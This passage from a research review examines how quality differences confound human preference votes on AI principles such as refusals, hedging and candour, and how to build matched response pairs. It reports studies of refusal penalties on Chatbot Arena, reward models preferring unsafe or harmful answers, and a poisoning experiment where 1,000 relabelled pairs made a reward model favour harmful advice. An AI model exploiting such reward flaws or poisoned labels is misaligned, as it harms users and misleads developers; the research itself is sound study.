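The sustainability result (−34 points) is an example of a value losing votes for another reason. Indifference to the environment is unlikely to be the main explanation, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so Movva and colleagues read the examples. One person had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning answer suggested a classic black tuxedo, and the losing one argued that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or thrift shopping. Another person, a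 beginner who wanted help building a website, got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. The sustainability answers brought up the environment when the user hadn't, and they left less room for what the user wanted to know.

Still, irrelevance may not fully explain the effect, which varied in strength with the raters' politics and country by more than chance would predict. Political groups would have less reason to differ if everyone were only marking down off-topic answers. Most of the penalty was probably for poor relevance and some of it was about the environment, but these votes don't show the exact proportions.

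The result for uncertainty in HH-RLHF has a different problem. The feature is described in full as a response that "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of giving a direct, specific answer". It combines candour, evasion and missing content because they usually occurred together in the data. A rater who valued candour and disliked evasion would often have to vote against the feature. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where honestly admitting doubt might help the person asking most.

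Two other rows suggest that raters don't object to every kind of hedge. In Community Alignment, making an answer depend on the person's circumstances had almost no effect on votes. One model wrote all the answers in that dataset, in a fairly consistent style, so a conditional answer probably contained about as much advice as a definite one. PRISM raters disliked both definitive opinions and refusals to give any opinion. They seem to have wanted an answer that engaged with the subject without taking sides too firmly. A simple count of votes for or against caution would not show this preference.

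The method describes some datasets much better than others. Movva and colleagues compared its predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same votes. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so much of what influenced the HH-RLHF raters is missing from the list. Each feature's figure is also adjusted only for length, so the −31 points for refusals include the effects of tone, missing content and anything else that usually comes with a refusal.

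### Ethical and technical refusals

Refusals offer a possible way to separate the value from the quality. An AI may refuse because it considers a request harmful or because it is unable to help. Both refusals leave the person without an answer, but only the first expresses an ethical position. If ethical refusals lose more votes than refusals from inability, the difference might measure how much people dislike that position.

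Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, compared ethical and technical refusals in 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, where voters write their own prompts and can declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted 88% of the test responses correctly into five categories. Declining to explain how to hack a computer is an ethical refusal, and declining to give the price of gold for lack of live data is a technical one. A response with a disclaimer mentions an ethical or technical limit but still attempts the task.

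| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of the time, but many of the other comparisons were ties rather than losses. With ties excluded, they won about 14% of the votes, compared with 26% for technical refusals and 52% for normal responses. Pasch also adjusted for which models were competing, what type of response the opponent gave, the length of both responses and how closely each matched the wording of the prompt. After these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and a technical one by 21.4.

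The difference between the two is about 16 points. On the simplest reading, a refusal loses 21 points for being unhelpful, and an ethical refusal loses another 16 for its ethics. That would mean people voted mostly on quality, but also substantially against the value.

The subtraction only works if the two kinds of refusal are otherwise alike, and the difference between their prompts is enough to make that doubtful. When someone asks for today's gold price, a rival model without live data can only guess or give an old figure, so declining to answer may not look much worse. When someone asks for a violent story, the rival can write the whole thing. The ethical refusal is then compared with a better response, so it would lose more often even if voters had no opinion about its ethics. Pasch's adjustment accounts for whether the opponent answered normally, but not for the quality of that answer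 or for the prompt.

Users probably also expect some refusals more than others. Someone who asks for a live price may half expect to hear that the model can't provide one, while someone who asks for a joke in bad taste knows that a chatbot can write jokes. Voters on Chatbot Arena judge responses to their own requests, and they are unlikely to believe that an AI should refuse what they just asked for. A random sample of the public might vote differently on the same pair.

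Ethical refusals also differ in tone, because they can sound like a lecture in a way that "I don't have access to live data" doesn't. Some of the extra 16 points could come from voters who accept the ethical judgment but dislike being lectured. The labelling rules may also make the comparison less precise, because Pasch counted refusals that gave both kinds of reason as ethical.

The results for disclaimers cast some doubt on the idea that voters penalize ethical language itself. When the model still attempted the task, mentioning an ethical concern lowered its chance of winning by 7.3 points, and mentioning a technical limit lowered it by 9.8. These effects are not clearly different given the margins of error. If voters simply disliked hearing about ethics, the ethical disclaimer should have done worse than the technical one. Here too, though, the two kinds of disclaimer appeared in responses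 to different prompts.

Pasch examined whether refusals fare better when the request is more clearly harmful. OpenAI's automated moderation tool flagged 796 of the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals. Refusals of those prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while refusals of the other 1,859 prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Refusals of requests the tool marked as illicit won 15% and lost 34%. Voters may well think refusing is more appropriate in these cases. But a rival model is also more likely to refuse a plainly harmful request, which would produce more ties and fewer losses regardless of what voters thought.

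Zheng and colleagues varied the type of response and the motive that participants imagined. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, and the motive accounted for 0.04%. This doesn't contradict Pasch, since a question about jokes stays fairly harmless even when the person asking has bad intentions.

A fairer test would give both refusals in response to the same request, such as one for a letter threatening a neighbour. One response would decline because the letter could frighten the neighbour, and the other because the letter-writing tool isn't working. If both were equally short and polite, and each was compared with the same finished letter, a difference in their win rates would be much better evidence of how voters react to the ethical reason. It would still not show whether voters objected to the principle itself or only to its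 use in this case.

### How opposite values can produce the same vote

Suppose that a refusal and a full answer compete and that 35% of raters choose the refusal, roughly the win rate implied by the Chatbot Arena figure from Movva and colleagues. Odds are a convenient way to see what could lie behind that number. At 35 votes to 65, the refusal's odds of winning are 0.54. They can be split into two parts:

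observed odds = odds at equal quality × effect of the quality gap

The first part is how people would vote if the refusal were as useful as the answer. The second is the votes the refusal loses because it is less useful. Very different combinations of the two give the same result.

| Vote at equal quality (refusal–answer) | Odds at equal quality | Effect of the quality gap | Observed vote |
|---|---|---|---|
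| 60–40 | 1.50 | Cuts the odds by 64% | 35–65 |
| 50–50 | 1.00 | Cuts the odds by 46% | 35–65 |
| 45–55 | 0.82 | Cuts the odds by 34% | 35–65 |

Most people support the refusal on principle in the first row, and most oppose it in the last. The observed vote determines only the product of the two parts, so we can't tell from it which row is true, however many people vote.

Adjusting for length doesn't solve this, because length is only one part of quality. A refusal can contain 70 words of apology while the other response answers the question in 70 words. Because the two are equally long, the calculation attributes any difference in their ratings to the refusal.

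Responses that take the same position but differ in quality are more informative. The ethical refusals on Chatbot Arena vary somewhat in this way. Pasch found that a refusal one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, and that refusals closer to the wording of the prompt also did a little better. Longer refusals often include a reason or offer an alternative, so voters apparently responded to the content of a refusal as well as to the refusal itself. For technical refusals, extra length made no clear difference. These comparisons are still between different prompts, and a model may write its longest refusals when refusing is easiest to defend.

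Even a vote based entirely on values can mislead about which value the voter holds. Yao and colleagues describe two people in Singapore who considered whether neighbours should press each other to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Both said it should remain a personal choice, but one prioritised educating people with facts and using resources responsibly, while the other prioritised people's freedom to choose how they live. Both would presumably vote for a response that left the decision to each household, and an analyst who counted both votes as support for personal freedom would be wrong about the first person.

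## What does the confound do to the labels and to a model trained on them?

A refusal that wins 35% of the votes may have the support of most raters or of very few, and collecting more votes doesn't settle which. A simple formula for how people choose explains why, and helps predict what a model will learn from those votes.

### How a principle can lose although raters favour it

Suppose that a rater's choice depends on whether each response follows the principle and on how good it is otherwise. The chance that the principle-following response wins is then

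P(principle-following response wins) = σ(βv·Δv + βq·Δq)

Here Δv is how much more closely that response follows the principle than its rival does, and Δq is how much higher its quality is. The weights βv and βq are how much raters care about each. The logistic function σ again turns the total into a probability, with a total of 0 giving 50%. This is the same rule that reward models use, except that the score here has two parts.

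In the tenant example, with invented numbers, the hedged answer follows the principle and the confident one doesn't, so Δv = 1. The hedged answer is also less useful, so Δq = −1.2. If βv = 0.8 and βq = 1.0, the total is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the hedged answer wins 40% of the votes. If the two answers were equally useful, the total would be 0.8 and the hedged answer would win 69%, even though the raters care about candour equally in both cases.

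The table shows the share of votes for the principle-following response at other quality gaps, with βq still at 1.0.

| Quality gap (Δq) | Raters who favour the principle (βv = 0.8) | Raters who are indifferent to it (βv = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 23% | 12% |
| −1.2 | 40% | 23% |
| −0.8 | 50% | 31% |
| 0 | 69% | 50% |
| +0.5 | 79% | 62% |

Raters who favour the principle stop giving most of their votes to the response that follows it once that response is more than 0.8 units worse. The last row shows the opposite error, where raters who don't care about the principle still give 62% of their votes to the response that follows it if that response is half a unit better.

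More votes make the misleading result look more certain. With 100 independent votes, a result of 40% has a 95% interval of about 30% to 50%. With 1,000 votes the interval is about 37% to 43%, and with 10,000 it is 39% to 41%. These intervals account only for chance in which votes the analyst collected, not for the quality gap. Ghafouri and colleagues argue more generally that developers need to know whether their votes measure the right thing before they worry about how to combine them.

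### Why the two weights can't be separated

If every pair has the same quality gap of −1.2, the votes determine only that βv − 1.2βq is about −0.4. As with the refusals, βv could be positive or negative. Raters might care a great deal about both candour and quality (βv = 2.0, βq = 2.0), or they might mildly dislike candour and care slightly about quality (βv = −0.16, βq = 0.2).

This changes if the gap varies. Suppose half of the 1,000 votes are on pairs with a gap of −1.2 and half are on pairs with a gap of −0.2. The hedged answer wins 40% of the first half and 65% of the second, so the totals inside the formula are −0.4 and 0.6. Raising the gap by one unit raises the total by 1.0, so βq is 1.0 and βv is 0.8. The 95% interval for βv runs from about 0.6 to 1.0, so the analyst can be confident that raters favour the principle.

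A little variation in the gap isn't enough to estimate βv precisely, though. If the two gaps were −1.2 and −1.1, the same number of votes would give an interval for βv from about −2.1 to 3.7, which includes both strong dislike and strong support.

The calculation also needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the votes. Pairs with small gaps must otherwise resemble pairs with large ones. If the best hedged answers were mostly about medicine, and raters valued candour more on medical questions, some of their support for candour would look like an effect of quality.

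Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, connect this problem to causal inference by treating the responses a person sees like treatments in a medical trial. One of their conditions is that every combination of relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data. If two features always occur together, nobody can separate their effects. For example, complete answers are usually long, so answers that are both complete and short may be too rare to learn from. In the tenant's case, the data would need some detailed answers that admit doubt and some thin ones that don't.

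Even with good variation, votes can't show whether a preference shared by every rater is a bias or a sign that the feature is worth having. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove this in *BA-DPO*, along with the result that votes can show how much more one rater favours a feature than another does. If every rater slightly prefers an assured tone, for example, the votes look the same whether assurance makes an answer better or only makes it seem better. They conclude that someone has to decide this on other grounds.

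### What a reward model learns instead

A reward model faces the same problem without a list of the features that matter. Any feature that predicts the chosen response helps it in training. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes this argument about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. Even when preferences depend only on the features that ought to matter, the chatbot can reduce its training error by relying on other features that correlate with them.

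A reward model could learn from pairs like the tenant's that confident, detailed answers are good, and from Chatbot Arena that an answer is good if it doesn't refuse. Either rule would predict many votes correctly. But the first would penalise a detailed answer that plainly states its gaps, which may be the answer raters would have liked best.

The usual test of a reward model can miss this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took responses already scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and labelled pairs of them with a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated.

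| Correlation in the training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | Accuracy when the correlation is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column, which developers normally check, hardly changes. The last column shows how the reward model performs when one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better, and the damage is much clearer there. A correlation of 0.6 isn't unusual, since the correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

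*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes an extreme version, in which a learned reward is almost perfect on held-out comparisons but leads to bad behaviour once a system is trained to maximise it. The system moves into situations where the correlations in the comparison data no longer hold.

Some benchmarks deliberately break the correlations. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model in the standard way and tested it on one of these, RM-Bench. Its accuracy was 91.3% on the easy pairs but only 41.3% on the hard ones, where style favours the worse response. Guessing would have scored 50%, so style was outweighing substance in the model's judgements of the hard pairs.

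Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested hedges directly in *One Bias After Another*. They gave five reward models the same answer with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

Missing detail can't explain these results, because the hedge was the only difference. But the reward models may have learned the bias because hedged responses in their training data were usually less detailed, or because raters simply disliked hedges. Fein and colleagues didn't trace the bias to its source, but training a chatbot on these scores would do little to encourage it to express doubt, even when it was wrong. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF could likewise learn to avoid all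 uncertainty, when the raters only wanted a helpful answer where one was possible.

### What happened when researchers swapped the labels

Movva and colleagues also measured how much a particular group of labels matters. They trained a small reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model gives the best response the highest score. On the safety questions it was right only 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to prefer the unsafe responses.

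The researchers then found the pairs that most strongly showed the anti-refusal preference. Typically, one response in the pair refused a toxic request, the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers swapped the labels to make the refusal the chosen response. After 1,000 swaps, accuracy on the safety questions had risen by 37 percentage points to 46.2%. Accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

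A limited set of labels had a large influence on how the reward model treated refusals. The experiment is much weaker evidence of what the voters valued. Movva and colleagues replaced the votes with the labels they considered safer, and a voter who wanted the harmful answer wouldn't call that a correction. The swaps only reversed the labels, so the refusals were no more useful than before, and the two responses in each pair still differed in both caution and content.

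The votes also determine how chatbots rank. When the researchers recalculated the Arena ratings with swapped labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

Labels on one subject can affect a reward model's judgments on others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) wrote pairs of sound and harmful advice, matched for length and hedging, and labelled the harmful advice as chosen. They then retrained a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs from either medicine or finance. Before retraining, the model had never preferred the harmful advice in their tests. Afterwards, it preferred harmful advice in 86% of pairs (after medical training) or 97% (after financial training) across the seven subjects it hadn't been retrained on. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points.

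An ordinary confound wouldn't do as much damage, because it doesn't reverse every label. But the experiment shows that a developer who looks only at an overall score could easily miss a serious change. Puri and Prakash also trained a control on pairs of equally sound medical advice, with the politer response labelled as chosen. That reward model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of test pairs, up from none, so even a harmless preference can weaken a reward model's other judgments if the training is narrow enough.

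### How training can exaggerate the vote

A chatbot trained on a 40–60 vote won't necessarily hedge 40% of the time. In theory, training that maximises the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, changes the balance between two answers like this:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(score gap ÷ penalty strength)

Suppose the chatbot originally gave the tenant each answer half the time, and the penalty strength is 0.1, a common setting. The 40% vote corresponds to a score gap of −0.4, which multiplies the odds of the hedged answer by exp(−4), or about 0.02, so the chatbot would give that answer about 2% of the time. If the two answers had been equally useful, the same raters, with the same views on candour, would have produced a gap of +0.8, and the chatbot would almost always have given the hedged answer.

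Real training often stops before it reaches this limit, but Ferrara and colleagues observed a result close to it. They ended each response with a signature and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured one group of first names. When two responses differed only in the name, the one with a favoured name got about 67% of the votes. A small model used those names 52% of the time before DPO and 99% afterwards.

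The effect was less consistent with real raters. In another dataset, longer answers and formatted answers each won roughly 73% of the votes. DPO made the same small model's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens (short pieces of text), but didn't clearly increase its use of formatting. A preference in the votes therefore indicates what a model may learn, but not how strongly it will learn it.

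### Training on quality gaps

Some developers create quality gaps on purpose because models learn from them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses, even if it could already write a better response than either.

They demonstrated this with a trivial feature, the number of sections with bold headings. Their model averaged 5.9 sections per answer before training.

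| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 sections to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The model trained to prefer three sections to two learned that more was better and turned nearly every word into a heading. Similarly, if the chosen answers are a little more confident than the rejected ones, a chatbot trained on them could become more confident than any answer the raters saw. In the last row, where the two responses had the same number of sections, training left that number almost unchanged. A developer teaching a principle would want quality to stay almost unchanged too.

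Geng and colleagues then used the idea to improve a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, training it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model over answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when it was trained on an established dataset built from much stronger models. Larger quality gaps between the chosen and rejected answers produced larger gains until the gap reached about half a point on a five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off.

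The developers of the open model Olmo 3 adopted the method, pairing good answers with deliberately poor ones to widen the gap (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that learning from such gaps also works for multi-step reasoning.

The method has limits. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and that making the rejected response worse adds little once the two clearly differ. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training on one set of pairs made a stronger model slightly worse at answering questions.

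Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, identify a more basic problem when the same two models write every pair. If one model always writes the chosen response, any habit that distinguishes it from the other helps to predict the label:

accuracy from one habit = ½ + ½ × difference in how often the two models show it

If the first model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, headings alone are enough to identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same models doesn't lower that rate. In one case, Curci and colleagues could perfectly separate the chosen and rejected answers to mathematics questions using only features such as bold text and headings.

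In experiments by Curci and colleagues, a small model gained an average of 4.8 points from a dataset with responses from many models and an AI judge, but lost an average of 0.1 when trained on pairs from only two models. The judge accounts for part of that difference. With nine models and no judge, three of the four models they trained improved more than with a single pair, but less than with the judge. Geng and colleagues had better results with two models, so a fixed pair doesn't always fail. Whether it works probably depends on how much the two models differ in quality and how much in habit.

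If a developer takes the principle-following responses from one model and the principle-violating ones from another, a chatbot trained on the pairs will tend to learn the first model's habits along with the principle, or possibly instead of it.

If the model that wrote the preferred answers also writes better, a chatbot trained on them may improve on ordinary benchmarks. Geng and colleagues obtained broad gains from pairs chosen only by the size of the model that wrote each answer. So if a developer trains a chatbot to prefer answers that cite their sources, and it gets better at mathematics and at following instructions, those gains don't by themselves show that learning to cite sources made it more capable. To credit the principle, the developer would need to show that the chatbot improved more than it would have from pairs with the same quality gap but no difference in how the answers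 cite sources.

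## How can two responses be written so that they differ only in the principle?

Developers can try to remove the quality gap before anyone votes by creating a matched pair, in which both responses are equally good but only one follows the principle. No single technique reliably produces a matched pair, so developers need to combine several. They can use the same model for both responses, write both from the same plan, turn one into the other with as few changes as possible, and rewrite both the same number of times.

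### One model for both responses

Having one model write both responses removes many of the differences in length, layout, tone and willingness to answer that come from using two models.

The PRISM and Community Alignment projects both told participants to start conversations about values, but they generated the answers differently. PRISM drew its opening answers independently from 21 models. Movva and colleagues found that these answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. On abortion, for example, some answers give concrete information and others decline to discuss it. The answers in Community Alignment, which came from one model, differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. The datasets also differ in their participants and languages, but how they generated answers is probably the main reason for the contrast.

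Asking one model the same question twice isn't enough, because the two answers may not differ on the principle. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. When a model wrote four answers independently, 15% of sets included at least one answer that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion, and 30% included at least one that leaned towards economic and physical security, averaged across models.

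Those figures rose to 60% and 53% when the researchers asked for all four answers at once. Their prompt began "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and didn't name any particular value. A model that writes the answers together can make each one unlike the ones before it.

Community Alignment mostly used this method. In the opening round of each conversation, three of the four answers came from a prompt of this kind, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The fourth answer may have been of higher quality because the model didn't also have to represent a particular value.

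Even when one model writes all the responses, they can differ enough in length, layout and detail to matter to raters. Lists mattered in Community Alignment, and length mattered in the later rounds of PRISM.

A developer who already knows which principle to test can give the model two opposite instructions. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, did this to create training data without human raters. They added a short description to each prompt, asking for a harmless response in one version and a harmful response in the other, and labelled the response to the "harmless" prompt as preferred. They recommend making the two prompts as similar as possible, ideally differing by only a word or two, so that the responses don't differ in unrelated ways.

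That advice is useful for matched pairs, but Yang and colleagues designed the rest of the method to produce pairs that were easy to label, and they expected the negative prompt to make the response worse. In one example, a person wants to make an insulting claim about someone. The harmless response explains that the claim is probably false and could have serious consequences. The harmful response cheerfully tells the person to go ahead, while admitting that nothing justifies the claim. A rater could reject the harmful response because it is absurd, without caring much about the harm.

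Opposite instructions can also produce two responses that barely differ, or that differ in the opposite direction from the one intended. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that models sometimes misunderstand such instructions and text generation is partly random. Somebody therefore has to check that each response matches its label.

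### One plan for both responses

For each prompt, the developer first writes a plan that lists the facts, the steps and their order, and a target length and layout. The model then writes both responses from the same plan, and only the instruction about the principle changes.

The table below rewrites both answers to the tenant from one plan.

| Part of the plan | Candid answer | Confident answer |
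|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Probably not." | "No, it isn't." |
| General rule | "A landlord may deduct for damage but not for ordinary wear." | Same wording |
| The tenant's case | "Scuff marks usually count as wear, but I can't be sure without knowing where you live and how deep yours are." | "Scuff marks count as wear, so your landlord has no right to keep any of your deposit because of them." |
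| Next steps | "Write to your landlord today, ask for an itemised list of deductions and the receipts, and attach the photos you took when you moved in. Give them fourteen days. If they don't pay, file in small claims court, where the filing fee is low and you don't need a lawyer." | Same wording |
| Length | 84 words | 84 words |

The answers now share 61 of their 84 words. Both give a verdict, apply the rule to the scuff marks and explain how to get the money back. If raters still prefer the confident answer, it can't be because only that answer mentions the small claims court.

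The two answers still differ in helpfulness, because only the candid one tells the tenant that where they live and how deep the marks are both matter. Having the confident answer say that scuff marks count as wear "wherever you live and however deep they are" would mention both factors, but it would also make an overconfident answer plainly false and give raters a new reason to reject it. It is probably better to accept the difference, because an AI that says it is unsure should usually say what it is unsure about.

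The identical steps are also slightly artificial. An adviser who wasn't sure of the local rules would normally suggest checking them before going to court. Adding that step to both answers would keep them equal but make the confident answer sound less confident. Adding it only to the candid answer would be more natural but give that answer an extra piece of advice. A developer has to choose between a realistic pair and an exact match, and should make the same choice throughout the dataset.

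Both responses can contain the same facts when the principle is about how certain an AI should sound, but not when it is a principle such as "present the main sides of a contested question", because the facts are then part of what has to differ. For the rent control question, the plan could require four arguments of similar length and detail in each response. The balanced response would have two arguments on each side, and the one-sided response would have all four on the same side.

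A plan also doesn't control how well the model writes. One response may read smoothly while the other reads like a list of points joined together, and the model may leave out an item without saying so. The developer needs to compare both finished responses with the plan.

### Minimal edits in both directions

A minimal edit changes only the parts of a response that the principle governs. For example, turning the confident tenant answer into the candid one means editing two of its six sentences.

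D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, made training pairs by revision. A small Llama model answered a prompt, and the stronger GPT-4-turbo revised that answer to produce the preferred response. To compare these pairs with pairs they had made in other ways, the researchers measured the share of tokens that the two responses in each pair had in common and the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other.

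| The two responses in the pair | Shared tokens | Character changes |
|---|---|---|
| A Llama answer and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 43% | 1,108 |
| Two answers from the same Llama model | 39% | 1,258 |
| A Llama answer and a new GPT-4-turbo answer | 24% | 1,607 |
| Two answers from other models | 18% | 1,203 |

The revised pairs were the most alike, but only slightly more so than two separate answers from one model. The edits weren't very small, because the researchers had asked GPT-4-turbo to make the answers clearer, more correct and more engaging. In one case it corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table and added a remark about the city being a culinary capital. Such improvements help when the aim is a better chatbot, but in a test of a principle they would recreate the quality gap between the two responses.

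The training results still support small edits. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response in both the revised pairs and the pairs with new answers. Training on the revised pairs raised the Llama model's score on a benchmark of hard questions by up to 7.65 points, and only one of the five training methods lowered it. With the new answers, the best gain was 2.45 points, and four of the five methods lowered the score. The model apparently learned more when the two responses had fewer unrelated differences.

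If the developer always starts with a confident answer and edits it to admit doubt, every candid answer will carry traces of editing. Starting half the pairs from candid answers avoids this, as long as the edits are equally noticeable in both directions.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tested whether they are. The researchers wanted to know which behaviours a reward model rewards. They added a behaviour to the lower-scoring response in a pair, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and checked whether the scores moved as expected. This works only if the edits leave everything else alone, so they developed a guided procedure:

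1. A language model checks that the behaviour is clearly present in one response and missing or much weaker in the other.
2. It copies out the exact phrases that show the behaviour.
3. A second prompt asks for an edit to those phrases or the text around them. It tells the editor to preserve all unrelated content, including the reasoning, errors, length and style.

They compared this procedure with a direct request to add or remove the behaviour, and with random edits, on a sample of 50 response pairs. Two AI judges scored each edit from 1 to 10. A high score meant that the edit changed the behaviour and left the rest of the response intact.

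| Editing method | Adding: GPT-5-mini's score | Adding: GPT-4.1-mini's score | Removing: GPT-5-mini's score | Removing: GPT-4.1-mini's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 9.60 | 9.49 | 9.32 | 9.19 |
| Direct request | 9.38 | 9.44 | 7.97 | 8.43 |
| Random edit | 3.17 | 3.33 | 1.82 | 4.21 |

When asked directly, models were noticeably worse at removing a behaviour than at adding one, but guidance almost eliminated the difference. A developer who simply asks a model to "take out the uncertainty" may therefore get a worse edit than one who asks it to "add some uncertainty". Developers who want to remove uncertainty should first find the exact hedges.

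One of their examples shows why removal is harder. Someone asks why cattle can fly, and the better response begins by saying that they can't. The editor couldn't remove this direct opening just by deleting the sentence, because that would have deleted the answer too. Instead, it put the explanation first and moved the conclusion to the end. Similarly, deleting "I can't be sure" from the tenant's answer wouldn't remove all the doubt, because the verdict would still be "Probably not."

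The scores are encouraging but not strong evidence that human readers would find the two versions equal in quality. GPT-5-mini both made and judged the edits, and no humans judged them. Each score also combines two questions, so a 9 could hide a small loss of content. Random edits are easy to beat because they don't try to change the chosen behaviour.

An edit that adds doubt can also add an unsupported claim. In another example from He and colleagues, a user says that a system's expected accuracy is about 70%, with about 2 points of variation between runs. The edited answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that performance will stay close to the estimate, although nothing in the question supports that figure. A rater might reward the answer for its apparent precision. The instruction to the editor should therefore forbid new facts and numbers.

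### The same number of rewrites

Even a careful edit to only one of the two responses can add polish that has nothing to do with the principle.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem using a feature that shouldn't affect a reward model's score, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change only how each review began. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. They then asked it to change the opening back, and scored all three versions with a reward model.

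| Version | Opening | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of…" | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some of…" | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some of…" | −5.6 |

The apparent effect of starting with a vowel depends on which versions the researchers compare:

original − rewrite = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

rewrite of the rewrite − rewrite = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

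Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that a vowel lowers the score by two points, but the typos caused that difference. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer because neither has any typos. Across all the reviews, the estimate from a single rewrite became more misleading as the researchers added typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

The method doesn't require perfect rewrites. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to start with a vowel, then changed that to "My ex-girlfriend" to remove the vowel. Both rewrites changed the original meaning in the same way, so they still matched each other.

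Reber and colleagues prove that the unwanted changes cancel out on average if they are equally likely whichever way the model is rewriting and if they affect the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the feature under study.

Hedges could easily break both conditions. A model that adds doubt to the tenant's answer might also cut the advice about receipts, and it probably wouldn't restore that advice when asked to remove the doubt. A spelling mistake may also do more damage to a confidently worded answer. And because the errors cancel only on average, any pair a rater sees may still be uneven.

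Comparing the two rewrites doesn't quite equalise the editing either, because the model has rewritten one version once and the other twice. If the second pass adds polish, the twice-rewritten version will have an advantage.

Starting from a neutral draft avoids this, because each response is then rewritten exactly once. For the tenant, the draft would contain the rule and the steps but no verdict. The developer would ask the model for one rewrite that says plainly what the model is unsure of, and for another, from the same draft, that reaches a conclusion without expressing doubt. The two instructions would otherwise be identical, telling the model to keep every fact, every step and the layout, and to correct nothing else.

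OpenAI equalised the number of rewrites in a follow-up to its CoVal study. Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people to judge responses to 140 of the original prompts. Of these, 685 had taken part in the first study and saw only prompts they had judged before. The other 297 were new participants from 31 countries. For each prompt, they ranked three responses:

- **Original:** the response that participants in the first study had ranked highest.
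- **Criteria-guided rewrite:** a version that a model revised up to three times, adding one of the participants' criteria each time.
- **Quality-only rewrite:** a version that a model revised the same number of times, aiming only for general helpfulness and clarity.

The quality-only rewrite controls for the effect of revision. People might prefer the criteria-guided rewrite to the original just because they like revised answers. If they also preferred it to the quality-only rewrite, extra polish would be a much less likely explanation.

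Hitzig and colleagues don't report how often one rewrite beat the other, only a result that combines all three comparisons. The data OpenAI released contains the original responses and the criteria, but not the rewrites or their rankings. In the combined result, the response that better satisfied the participants' criteria won a little over 60% of the time, among both returning and new participants. Some of those comparisons set a revised response against an unrevised one, so polish may have contributed to the win rate.

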